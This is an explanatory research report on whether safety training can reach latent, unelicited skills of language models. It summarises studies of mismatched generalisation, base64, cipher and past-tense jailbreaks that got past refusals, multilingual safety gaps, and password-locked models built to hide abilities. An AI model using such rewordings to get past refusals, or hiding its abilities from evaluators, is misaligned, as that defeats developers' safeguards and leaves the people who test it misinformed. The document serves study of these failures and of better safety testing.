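# Should safety training target capabilities nobody has yet elicited from a model?

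## Safety training and the skills it has not seen

A large language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people use it to answer questions, translate, write code and carry out tasks. Before release, developers usually give a model safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests or answer them within safe limits. They can check the result only on the skills and phrasings that somebody thinks to try. Models also have latent capabilities, which are things they can do with the right prompt, tools or light training but that nobody has yet observed. For instance, a model may be able to read a language or text encoding that no tester has used. Whether safety training can work for such skills before anyone finds them is an open question that depends partly on how training works.

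### How developers train a model to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training text well. This takes weeks or months and billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Nobody chooses which individual skills the model learns along the way. The result is a base model, which *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes as a "document generator" that continues whatever text it receives. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) treats further training as necessary because a base model reproduces the patterns in its data indiscriminately, including misinformation and abuse.

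The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers so that it produces similar ones. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, learned from roughly 13,000 human-written demonstrations. *From Tokens To Agents* reports that modern collections often contain millions of examples, with synthetic ones mixed in.

Reinforcement learning from feedback then trains the model on its own answers. People rank several answers to one prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and training shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers have another AI system judge the answers, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of correctness can replace these judgements.

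Safety training applies the same methods to harmful and borderline prompts. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's version. Each prompt belongs to a safety category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written policy. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model receives the prompt and the policy, reasons through the policy and answers, and a judge model discards the unsafe answers. The developer then trains the new model on the prompts, reasoning and answers that remain, with the policy removed, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it. The reinforcement stage originally rewarded the model for choosing correctly between complying and refusing.

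That choice depended heavily on wording. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details when asked a neutral question about igniting a fireworks material, but refused a blunter question that asked for the same facts. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for the answer's helpfulness and one for its safety. A very helpful but clearly harmful answer scores 1 × 0 = 0, while a refusal that points to safe alternatives might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. In OpenAI's controlled comparison, the new reward made a model safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and left it about as safe as before on openly malicious ones.

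Simply training models to refuse more also makes them refuse harmless requests. *TukaBench* (2026), a test in English and several African languages, found refusal rates often near 50% on harmless prompts.

### The problem of unknown capabilities

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard statement of the difficulty. According to Section 3.2.5, pretraining gives models skills nobody predicted, and existing safety fine-tuning can mitigate an undesirable capability only if developers know of it. An unknown capability may stay active after developers have dealt with all the others. It may be harmful in itself, and it may also give attackers a way to exploit the model, much as a software flaw does when attackers find it before the maker. The survey's example is GPT-4, which could read and answer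 text in base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Attackers used that skill to get around the model's refusals.

Refusal sometimes reaches skills that nobody trained it for, so the claim is too strong if taken literally. An earlier passage in the same survey reports that developers did most of their fine-tuning in English, yet its effects carried over to many other languages, though not to base64 or to some languages with little text online. A weaker claim about assurance still holds. Developers cannot check whether refusal has reached a skill they do not know the model has, and they cannot yet predict when it will. Researchers call it mismatched generalisation when a skill extends to inputs that safety training does not reach.

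There is also some reason to expect the skill itself to survive safety training. Several studies reviewed by Anwar and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes only a small change on top of what a model learned in pretraining, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, still reports that view of safety fine-tuning. On this view, a model that refuses a request still has the ability to answer it.

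### Input form and kind of harm

GPT-4's developers already knew about the kinds of harmful requests that attackers sent in base64. They were surprised by the input form, meaning the language, encoding or format that carries a request. A new kind of harm is a different problem. If a model becomes able to find software flaws that no earlier model could find, a user may ask in plain English for something the developer has never written a policy on.

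Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, built a test that varies the topic of a request and its form separately. They wrote or collected ten unsafe requests for each of 44 topics, 440 in all, then rewrote every request in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, translations and ciphers, which added 8,800 more. Models of the time refused some topics and some forms more often than others. They also found that ten older test sets covered topics unevenly, with requests about self-harm less than a third as common as requests about fraud.

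Results on new input forms should be read differently from results on new kinds of harm. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models failed to comply with 95% of requests about violent crimes but only 47% of those for specialised advice. Some of that gap may be deliberate, since many developers are content for a model to discuss law or medicine. Nobody has a comparable reason to let a model explain in Igbo what it declines to explain in English. Training for a new input form only has to extend existing decisions about what to refuse, whereas a new kind of harm requires someone to make that decision first, and better transfer of old refusals may not settle it.

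### What developers may know about a skill

The simplest case is a skill that developers know about and have tested. But *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim describes only a testing configuration unless it specifies how the testers elicited the skill. The audit cites work by the evaluation group METR, which found that on certain agentic tasks (multi-step tasks a model carries out by itself) the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version.

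A skill may instead be present without anyone having observed it. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues noted in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) that researchers had repeatedly elicited such skills, sometimes long after a model's release. The hidden part of a skill can be large. In an older example, GPT-4 solved 53.9% of the problems in the MATH mathematics test under ordinary conditions and 84.3% with special prompting and a tool for running code.

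Other skills appear only after light fine-tuning. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Models have billions of parameters, so these are tiny changes, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can make them.

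Last, a model may lack a skill during safety training and gain it later, either through further training or from outside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a model that never learned a dangerous skill may still acquire it through tools such as online retrieval. Models routinely gain skills after safety training because developers update them after release and connect them to new software.

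The boundary between bringing a skill out and creating one is less sharp than those descriptions suggest. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, proposed to draw it with what they call accessible support: the behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and training. Their argument rests on a property of reinforcement learning that penalises a model for straying from its starting point. At the optimum, for two possible answers *a* and *b*,

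log (new odds of *a* over *b*) = log (old odds) + (reward of *a* − reward of *b*) / β,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model gives answer *a* once for every thousand times it gives *b*. Since the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, *a* draws level once its reward advantage reaches 6.9β. A rare skill can therefore become common quite suddenly, with nothing new created. If the base model never gives *a*, no finite reward helps, and the skill has to come from new data, search or tools. Li and Liu accept that what counts as reachable depends on the budget and on how one samples, so a skill out of reach for a hobbyist may be within reach for a well-funded laboratory.

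Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent skill and an absent one can look identical from outside. They propose measuring how much a model has to learn before it shows the skill. For each training example, they take the model's loss just before it trains on that example (roughly, the bits of information its prediction lacks), subtract the finished model's average loss on fresh examples, and add up the differences. Suppose a model starts 3 bits worse than its final level. If a single example closes the gap, the total is 3 bits. If the gap closes steadily over 1,000 examples, the total is about 1,500. Experiments in *Bits That Count* found this sort of contrast in real models. Eliciting an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, and a few bits from one example were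 often enough to unlock much of an existing skill. The method needs training examples of the skill, so it offers little help with skills that nobody has imagined.

### Exposure

Two quantities decide how much harm a skill can do through a given input form. Let *u* be the chance that the model understands a harmful request in that form and is able to answer it, and let *r* be the chance that it then refuses. The exposure, *e*, is the chance that a request gets a harmful answer:

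*e* = *u*(1 − *r*)

A hypothetical model barely reads some language (*u* = 0.05), and refusal has not transferred to that language at all (*r* = 0), so exposure is 0.05. Its successor reads the language well (*u* = 0.9). If refusal still has not transferred, exposure rises to 0.9, although nobody has weakened any safeguard. If refusal transfers at *r* = 0.95, exposure is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, slightly below where it started. To keep exposure at 0.05, the successor must refuse about 94.4% of the requests it understands.

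With the same numbers, testing the weaker model gives little warning. If *u* = 0.05, a tester who sends 100 harmful requests can expect about five harmful answers if refusal has failed completely, and probably none if it works 95% of the time. Both results look reassuring. For a skill that does not exist yet, *u* is zero, so no test can reveal *r*.

Experiments on retrieval tools support keeping the two quantities separate. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models 296 harmful requests in English and six other languages, each with the address of a web page that would help. A model first decided whether to fetch the page and then wrote its answer. The researchers compared answers across languages for the requests where a model had fetched the page when asked in English. In four closed-weight models, which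 outsiders can use but not download, the share of harmful answers rose from 45.2% in English to between 66.0% and 83.9% in the other languages. In four small open-weight models, it fell from 68.9% to between 52.5% and 67.4%.

The small models' harm rate dropped mainly on requests they failed to understand, not because the models had become more careful. In a related test, which kept the request in English but required an answer in Chinese or Hindi, the researchers audited the small models' non-harmful answers and classed only 40.0% as genuine refusals. Another 51.5% cited language difficulties or made no usable sense. In terms of the formula, the small models lost *u*, while the larger ones kept most of *u* and lost *r*. An automatic judge labeled the answers for harm. Its scores exactly matched a native speaker's on 78% to 85% of answers in the three languages checked, so the direction of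 the changes is more trustworthy than their size. All four closed-weight models date from 2025.

Estimating *u* alone is hard, even with harmless requests, which a model has no reason to refuse. *TukaBench* found more off-target or incoherent answers to harmless prompts in African languages, but the models it tested also refused many of those prompts outright, and a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have answered. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) points out that *r* can be low for two reasons. The model may not register that a request is harmful, or it may register the harm and answer anyway. The outputs look the same, but the two faults may call for different training.

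### Three meanings of "target"

One way to target an unelicited capability is to list the skills a model is likely to have and train it to refuse harmful requests that use each one. OpenAI takes this approach to kinds of harm, with a separate policy for each category. A developer could do the same for input forms by listing the world's written languages and common encodings, including languages nobody has shown the model can read. The method fails for skills the developer does not think to list, and for skills so weak at the time of training that the model cannot learn from the examples.

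Targeting unelicited capabilities can also mean training refusal to generalise, without listing specific skills. The developer trains on some input forms or harms, tests on others held out of training, and hopes that success on those predicts success on forms nobody has considered. Judging the answer instead of the request, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, is a modest step in this direction because a harmful answer is harmful however the question was worded, though the judge must still be able to read the answer.

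In the remaining sense, targeting capabilities means removing whatever the model does not need, so that refusal matters less. *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, an early agenda for this work, gave as a main motive preventing failures that nobody can elicit or even anticipate before deployment. It distinguished a blacklist, which removes named abilities, from a whitelist, which keeps only those that the intended use requires. A blacklist has the same limit as a list of skills for refusal training, since somebody has to name each entry. A whitelist avoids this limit and suits a model with a narrow job. Deciding what to keep is much harder for a general assistant, because users value it for answering questions that its developers did not foresee.

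## How models acquire skills that nobody has tested

Developers can plan for a model's future skills only if those skills appear predictably. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether they do, mostly using plots of test scores against model size.

### Sudden jumps in test scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training compute (the number of calculations used in training) grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² calculations. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply at about five times that amount.

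People could also misjudge why a model failed at a given scale. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the same test with much more compute and none of the architectural changes they had proposed.

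In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a task has *L* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the test gives credit only when every step is right. If the steps are independent,

score = *p*ᴸ

On a 20-step task, a per-step accuracy of 0.90 gives a score of 12%, and 0.99 gives 82%.

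| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all 20 steps are right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.3% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily, while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the early improvement even harder to detect. On 200 questions, a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.75 would probably get none or one right, and the tester might well record the skill as absent.

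Schaeffer and colleagues checked the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they added test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported.

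This is only partly reassuring, because someone who wants a finished 20-step result cares about the middle column of the table, which does jump. A developer who tracks accuracy on individual steps has a chance of seeing the jump coming, but only if they know which task to track.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, doubt that smoother measures are always better. If the correct sum is 9,724 and a model answers 2,724, a measure that gives credit for each correct digit would rate the answer three-quarters right, although it is off by 7,000. They also cite tasks, including French-to-English translation, on which scores jumped even though the scoring rule gave partial credit.

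### Where the dispute stands

Later evidence suggests that scoring does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the correct answer during training, a measure that can change gradually. That probability still began to rise abruptly once the model's overall prediction error fell below a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures jumped at the same time. The late-2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others.

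Chance also seems to affect which skills a model acquires. Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random starting point. Near the size at which the skill appeared, the runs split into those that had the skill and those that did not, and the share that had it rose smoothly with size. The split also appeared under a continuous measure when the researchers partly reset and retrained two small language models 80 times. Developers usually train one large model at a time, so on this account whether it acquires a skill may depend partly on luck. Testing an earlier run of the same recipe would not establish whether the new model has the skill.

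The training mixture can also have thresholds. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary web text mixed with made-up biographies. Below a certain share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. There was a similar threshold for model size. Nobody has shown that rare languages and encodings behave like rare facts, but if they do, a modest change in the data or the model's size could let a model use one that it couldn't use before.

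Sharp transitions are harder to see across many models. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed scores from more than 5,000 models on twelve benchmarks and found gradual, sometimes uneven change, with none of the classic jumps. This fits the results from repeated runs, because averaging over many models hides when any one of them changed.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think most of this argument misuses the word "emergence". In complexity science, emergence requires a new and simpler description of how a system works inside, and a jump in a test score is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. They have a point about the word, but a safety team has to deal with a new skill whether or not it meets that definition.

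The most useful recent work for planning estimates limits on performance rather than the shape of individual curves. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model can perform after post-training, meaning all the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. They gathered thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated a ceiling, the score that 98% of post-trained models stay below. An S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute fitted these ceilings well. At 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling was about 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

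Zhang and colleagues then fitted the curve to one period's models and checked it against the next period's. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the line came within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Mathematics was the main exception, because its ceiling kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling on the hard problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Better data and longer pretraining may explain part of that rise. Even so, a developer who had used the early results to estimate a limit for small models would have put it far too low. They accept that a new kind of training could push up the other ceilings too.

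### What a forecast score leaves out

Even if the forecasts were perfect, a developer could know that next year's model will score 70% on a reasoning test and still not know whether it can read base64 or Igbo.

One reason a new skill can go unnoticed is that it barely changes a model's average error if it applies to very little of the text. Donoway and colleagues show that if a model learns a rule that lowers its prediction error by Δ bits on a fraction π of its text, its average error falls by only about πΔ. Suppose an encoding makes up one part in 100,000 of the text, and learning to read it saves 2 bits per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The average then falls by 0.00002 bits, far too little to notice on a training curve, even though the model may have gone from no fluency in the encoding to good fluency.

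Benchmark scores are closer to actual skills than prediction error is, but they are harder to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) begins by noting that prediction error follows well-established laws as models grow, while the evidence for specific skills is much less conclusive. Two models with the same average error can also have very different skills. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which this happened when the test material differed from the training material.

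Forecasts mostly capture a general factor. Zhang and colleagues found that three common patterns accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores across their six benchmarks, and only one of them clearly rose with compute. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found that two standard methods of summarising models' abilities do not separate this sort of general factor from model size. A better model of the general factor may improve forecasts for existing tests, but it will not identify an input form that appears in none of them.

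A developer could instead search the training data, since a model that has seen no Igbo presumably cannot read it. For languages, this works better than forecasting, though web text is so large and mixed that it contains small amounts of almost anything. It works less well for skills that a model can piece together from other material.

### Skills learned from neighbouring data

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) tested how far such piecing together can go. They trained small models to predict moves in chess games after removing every game that contained a check, an attack on the king that the player must answer immediately. They then showed the models the first check in unseen games. The models ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies in 65% to 68% of games. Models trained on the full data did so in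 68% to 71%.

In a related experiment, the games still contained checks, but the model received no training on how to answer them. It put about 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. But when two or more replies were legal, the legal reply it ranked highest was the move played in the game 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained model. A tester who only watched it play might reasonably have concluded that it could not handle check, because it would have broken the rules about half the time.

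When Marosi and Antal restored the training on replies to check, the model shifted a third of its probability away from moves that ignored the check after only a million tokens, 0.9% of what a new model needs to learn the skill. Its ranking of the legal replies did not change, presumably because it had little left to learn there. To test whether the model had simply become good at learning anything, they also taught it a scrambled rule that was equally hard for a new model. From the same starting points, the model needed between 2.4 and 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one.

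A language model with 7 billion parameters showed a similar result after 97% of the documents about Rust, a programming language, were filtered out of its training data. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a model trained on unfiltered data. Once trained on the full data, it closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

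When models scored near the bottom on a withheld skill, their test scores were a poor guide to how much data they would need to acquire it. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of training runs and predicted which run would need less data. Predictions based on the models' current scores were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Predictions were right 85% of the time when based on how far a comparison model was from the target level, where the comparison model had trained on the skill's data and made the same general progress. The closer the comparison model was to the target, or the further past it, the less data the model trained without the skill's data needed. In chess and web text, each unit past the target (in log odds) cut the data needed about tenfold.

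To use that measure, a developer has to identify the skill and train another model on data for it. The measure could help with a known danger, such as knowledge of a particular class of weapon, but not with a skill nobody has thought of. Most of these experiments also used small models in narrow domains. Still, models needed less data to acquire a withheld skill as they improved, so a skill that seemed hard to teach one generation may need very little data in the next.

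### Drawing out skills after training

Research on elicitation studies how outsiders can get more from a model that already exists. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much more they could get. They surveyed prompting methods, tools, surrounding software, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on generated data, and compared them using a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a technique raises a model's score by as much as multiplying its training compute by *k* would, the gain is *k*. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points on some test, a technique that adds seven points has a gain of 10⁰·⁷, or about 5.

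Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures are converted from other people's published results, and each applies only to the task it was measured on. They still suggest that a test with plain prompts could greatly understate what users would get from the same model a year later.

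*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) studied the gap during training between learning a skill and showing it. The researchers trained small image generators on simple shapes that varied in features such as colour and size, and left out some combinations. Ordinary prompts for a missing combination failed at first and succeeded later in training. While the prompts still failed, the researchers could produce the missing combination by adjusting the model's internal activity directly. The model had therefore learned to combine the features before it could respond properly to a request for them. These were toy image models, so the result shows that such a gap can exist but is little evidence of how common it is in language models.

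It is hard to tell whether an elicitation method has fully recovered a real latent skill, because nobody knows how well the model can perform. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* by hiding skills on purpose. They fine-tuned a model to perform at its full ability when a prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough, and fine-tuning on one locked skill frequently unlocked others, even some locked with different passwords. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could grade answers but had no demonstrations.

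Training a model in one skill does not always improve related skills. Marosi and Antal trained a chess model that had never seen a check on about 3,000 replies to checks by knights, which a player cannot block. The probability it gave to legal moves in that situation rose from 0.57 to 0.90. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35. Password-locked models may respond differently because a single lock hides abilities they already have, and training can remove that lock, whereas the chess model had never practised either kind of reply.

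Hofstätter and colleagues suspected that ordinary password locks were too easy to break. For *The Elicitation Game* (2025), they built a second kind of locked model using circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal representations when it is about to use the hidden skill. They compared prompting, fine-tuning, and steering as ways to recover the skill. Steering adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity as it runs.

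On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill from both kinds of model, but steering did not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. An evaluator who relied on prompting would therefore have found the multiple-choice skill in that model but missed the coding skill. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the necessary access. Outside evaluators often lack it, at least when the developer keeps the model's weights private.

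*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of plain text. A mathematics course could not fit in 200 bytes, so most of what the fine-tuned model used must have been in the model before fine-tuning.

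The share of the gap recovered followed an S-shaped curve as the number of parameters grew. This pattern held across several task types, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models, and persisted when models could use more computation for each answer. But "up to half" describes the best results, and some of the gap may have had little to do with the skill. Donoway and colleagues warn that early gains in fine-tuning often come from learning the expected format. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might answer "4" or "a simple addition problem", and a single example is enough to show which the tester wants. The researchers recommend scoring only the part of the answer that depends on the skill.

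### Telling elicitation from creation

If a model shows a new skill after light training, its developer needs to know whether the training created the skill or the model already had it. Anyone with a good prompt may be able to elicit an existing skill, while creating one may require data or equipment that few people have.

To apply the idea of accessible support that Li and Liu proposed, a tester samples many answers from the model before fine-tuning and checks whether any of them succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

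1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

A model that succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001 per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. If fine-tuning then makes it succeed every time, its score rises from almost 0 to 100%, but Li and Liu would still call this elicitation. They class the original behaviour as a tail behaviour, meaning one that is rare but available, and distinguish it from behaviours the model already produces reliably, which training only makes more consistent.

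Harder cases lie behind what Li and Liu call barriers. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 5% of the time, the chance of doing all ten in one attempt is about 1 in 10¹³, so no realistic amount of sampling would succeed. But if a program checks each step and lets the model retry until it gets that step right, the model needs only about 20 tries per step, or 200 in all. The model's parameters are unchanged, but Li and Liu count this as creation because the model and program together reach behaviour that ordinary sampling could not.

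Li and Liu ran no experiments and offer no standard budget that would let two laboratories compare their answers. But a developer can set the budget to what a realistic user would have and ask whether that user could reach the skill. The checking program in the example is ordinary software of the kind people already build around models, so a developer who tests a bare model would miss any skill that depends on such software.

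### Extraction and ordinary use

The methods described so far estimate the most that someone could deliberately get a model to do. Fine-tuning on a specific task gives a fairly strong estimate, because if a capable team with good demonstrations cannot get a model to do something, ordinary users with prompts probably cannot either.

For safety training, developers need to know which inputs will elicit the skill once the model is in use, because refusal has to work on the inputs people actually send. A high score after fine-tuning shows that the model has the skill or is close to having it, but doesn't show whether a user would elicit it with a polite question, a particular layout or a rare language. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal, so a fine-tuned copy is a poor guide to how the released model will respond.

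Ordinary sampling gives only a weak bound on how often an unseen skill appears in use. If a tester sends *n* prompts drawn at random from real use and never sees the skill, then with 95% confidence it appears in at most about 3/*n* of such prompts. With 3,000 prompts, the bound is one in a thousand, or up to 100,000 requests a day for a service that receives 100 million. The bound also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones, but people trying to get around refusals will deliberately write prompts that are different.

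Even an evaluator who can elicit a skill has to name it first. Users send whatever occurs to them, and sometimes find that the model is good at a task they never set out to test.

### Skills discovered after release

Some of the clearest dated cases are from 2020 to 2023, and all of them began with an ordinary prompt.

In 2022, Kojima and colleagues reported that GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in 2020, solved reasoning problems better when the prompt told it to think step by step, without worked examples. Anyone with access to the model could have tried that instruction two years earlier. Wei and colleagues list this among the abilities of the largest GPT-3 model.

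OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after spending about six months on its safety. *Jailbroken*, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, described the model's base64 weakness in July. In August, *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, by a separate group, reported that the model could also converse in ciphers, where it again refused much less often than in plain English. Both groups were looking for failures, and they published four to five months after the release.

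The quickest of these discoveries was of a harmless skill, chess. In September 2023, OpenAI released a version of GPT-3.5 that continued text instead of chatting. Within days, users found that it played chess well if they gave it the game as a plain list of moves. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated its rating at about 1,750, the level of a good club player. Chat models from the same period often made illegal moves, so a tester who had only asked a chat model to play would have concluded that the whole family of models was bad at chess.

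These cases suggest what undiscovered skills tend to look like, but not how many remain, because the record includes only the skills that someone has found. In each case, the outsiders elicited the skill without adding knowledge to the model. They changed a phrase, an encoding or the layout of the page, which a developer could in principle have tried before release.

### What developers can find before release

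A developer can ask a model 50 harmless questions in each of 300 languages and encodings with 15,000 prompts, which take very little compute compared with training a large model. The best time to run these tests may be before safety training, when refusals are less likely to hide what the model understands. A developer can't tell from a low score alone whether the model is close to having the skill, as the chess models showed, but fine-tuning on a few examples gives some indication.

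Codes that people make up are harder to cover. There are 26 factorial ways to swap the letters of the English alphabet, about 4 × 10²⁶, which is too many to list, and a user can explain a new one in the prompt. A developer can still invent a few dozen at random and test whether the model learns them from a short explanation. If it does, the model has a general skill that lets it read a huge number of codes, including ones nobody has used yet.

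However, the results go out of date when a model is updated or connected to new tools, so each change calls for another sweep. A failure is also weaker evidence than a success, since a better prompt might have worked.

New kinds of harm are even harder to test for. A tester can write a question in Igbo without knowing anything about the model, but to test for a dangerous skill, somebody has to think of it, set a task and judge the answers. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning revealed hidden skills less reliably without good demonstrations. Testers are likely to lack such demonstrations when the model is better at a task than they are.

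## Why refusal can fail to follow a skill

Researchers still build on an explanation that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in *Jailbroken* (2023) for why refusal sometimes fails to extend to a new skill.

### Mismatched generalisation

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" identifies two ways for safety training to fail. The first is a conflict between objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to refuse, and a user can word a harmful request so that refusing would conflict with those other aims. The second is mismatched generalisation, which matters more for untested skills.

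A large enough model learns to read base64 from its pretraining text, and once fine-tuning has taught it to follow instructions, it also follows instructions written in base64. Safety training uses a smaller and narrower set of requests, which probably includes nothing as unnatural as base64. The model therefore hasn't been trained to refuse requests in that form, and it answers them like any other instruction.

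The narrowness of the safety data can't be the whole explanation. The examples that teach a model to follow instructions are probably also mostly in ordinary language, yet the model still follows instructions written in base64. Something else must make refusal carry over less readily than helpfulness, and the hypothesis doesn't explain what.

To test the idea, Wei and colleagues took or adapted 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. They sent each one in plain English and in a range of altered forms, then labelled every response by hand. The results for two OpenAI models were:

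| Model and input form | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, plain English | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, base64 | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4, plain English | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-4, base64 | 34% | 66% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read the encoded requests, so its 3% rate didn't predict GPT-4's 34%. GPT-4 gave no unclear responses, so *u* is near 1 and *r* is about 0.66.

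GPT-4 still refused about two-thirds of the encoded requests, so refusal had partly transferred, unless OpenAI's safety data contained some base64. The companies keep that data private, so outsiders could not check, and Wei and colleagues accept that their evidence for the hypothesis is indirect. The sample is also small, since GPT-4's 34% amounts to 11 answers.

### Why a bigger model may not help

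Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would fix neither the conflict between objectives nor mismatched generalisation. The objectives conflict because of what training rewards. InstructGPT's training, for example, penalised the model for drifting away from the base model, so a larger version would face the same trade-off. A larger model also learns to read more forms of input, but its size doesn't add examples of refusal in those forms. Wei and colleagues suggested that GPT-5 might be able to follow instructions in a simple letter-shifting cipher, which GPT-4 could not do reliably.

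This shows that scale isn't guaranteed to close the gap, but not that the gap must grow. A larger model might also learn to refuse more broadly from the same examples. Comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 doesn't show whether scale widens the gap, because the two differed in safety training as well as ability. Some role-play attacks also worked considerably less well on GPT-4.

Wei and colleagues concluded that developers need safety-capability parity, meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. The need is clearest for a separate filter, because a small model that can't read base64 can't flag a harmful request or answer written in it. Human reviewers have the same difficulty with text they can't decode, so Wei and colleagues expected future models to need safeguards built from models of similar ability.

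When the model itself does the refusing, parity of understanding is automatic, because the same network reads the request and decides how to respond. GPT-4 evidently understood the encoded requests it answered, so parity may be necessary, but it isn't enough. A model can understand a request and still fail to apply what it learned about refusing.

### Requests in the past tense

A year later, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reported a similar gap in ordinary English in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They had a language model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, up to 20 times each, and counted a request as answered if any version got a harmful reply. The share of requests GPT-4o answered rose from 1% to 88%. Some of that rise came from the repeated attempts, but a single rewording was enough for 57% of the requests. The share rose from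 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0% to 27% for Llama-3 8B, a small open-weight model.

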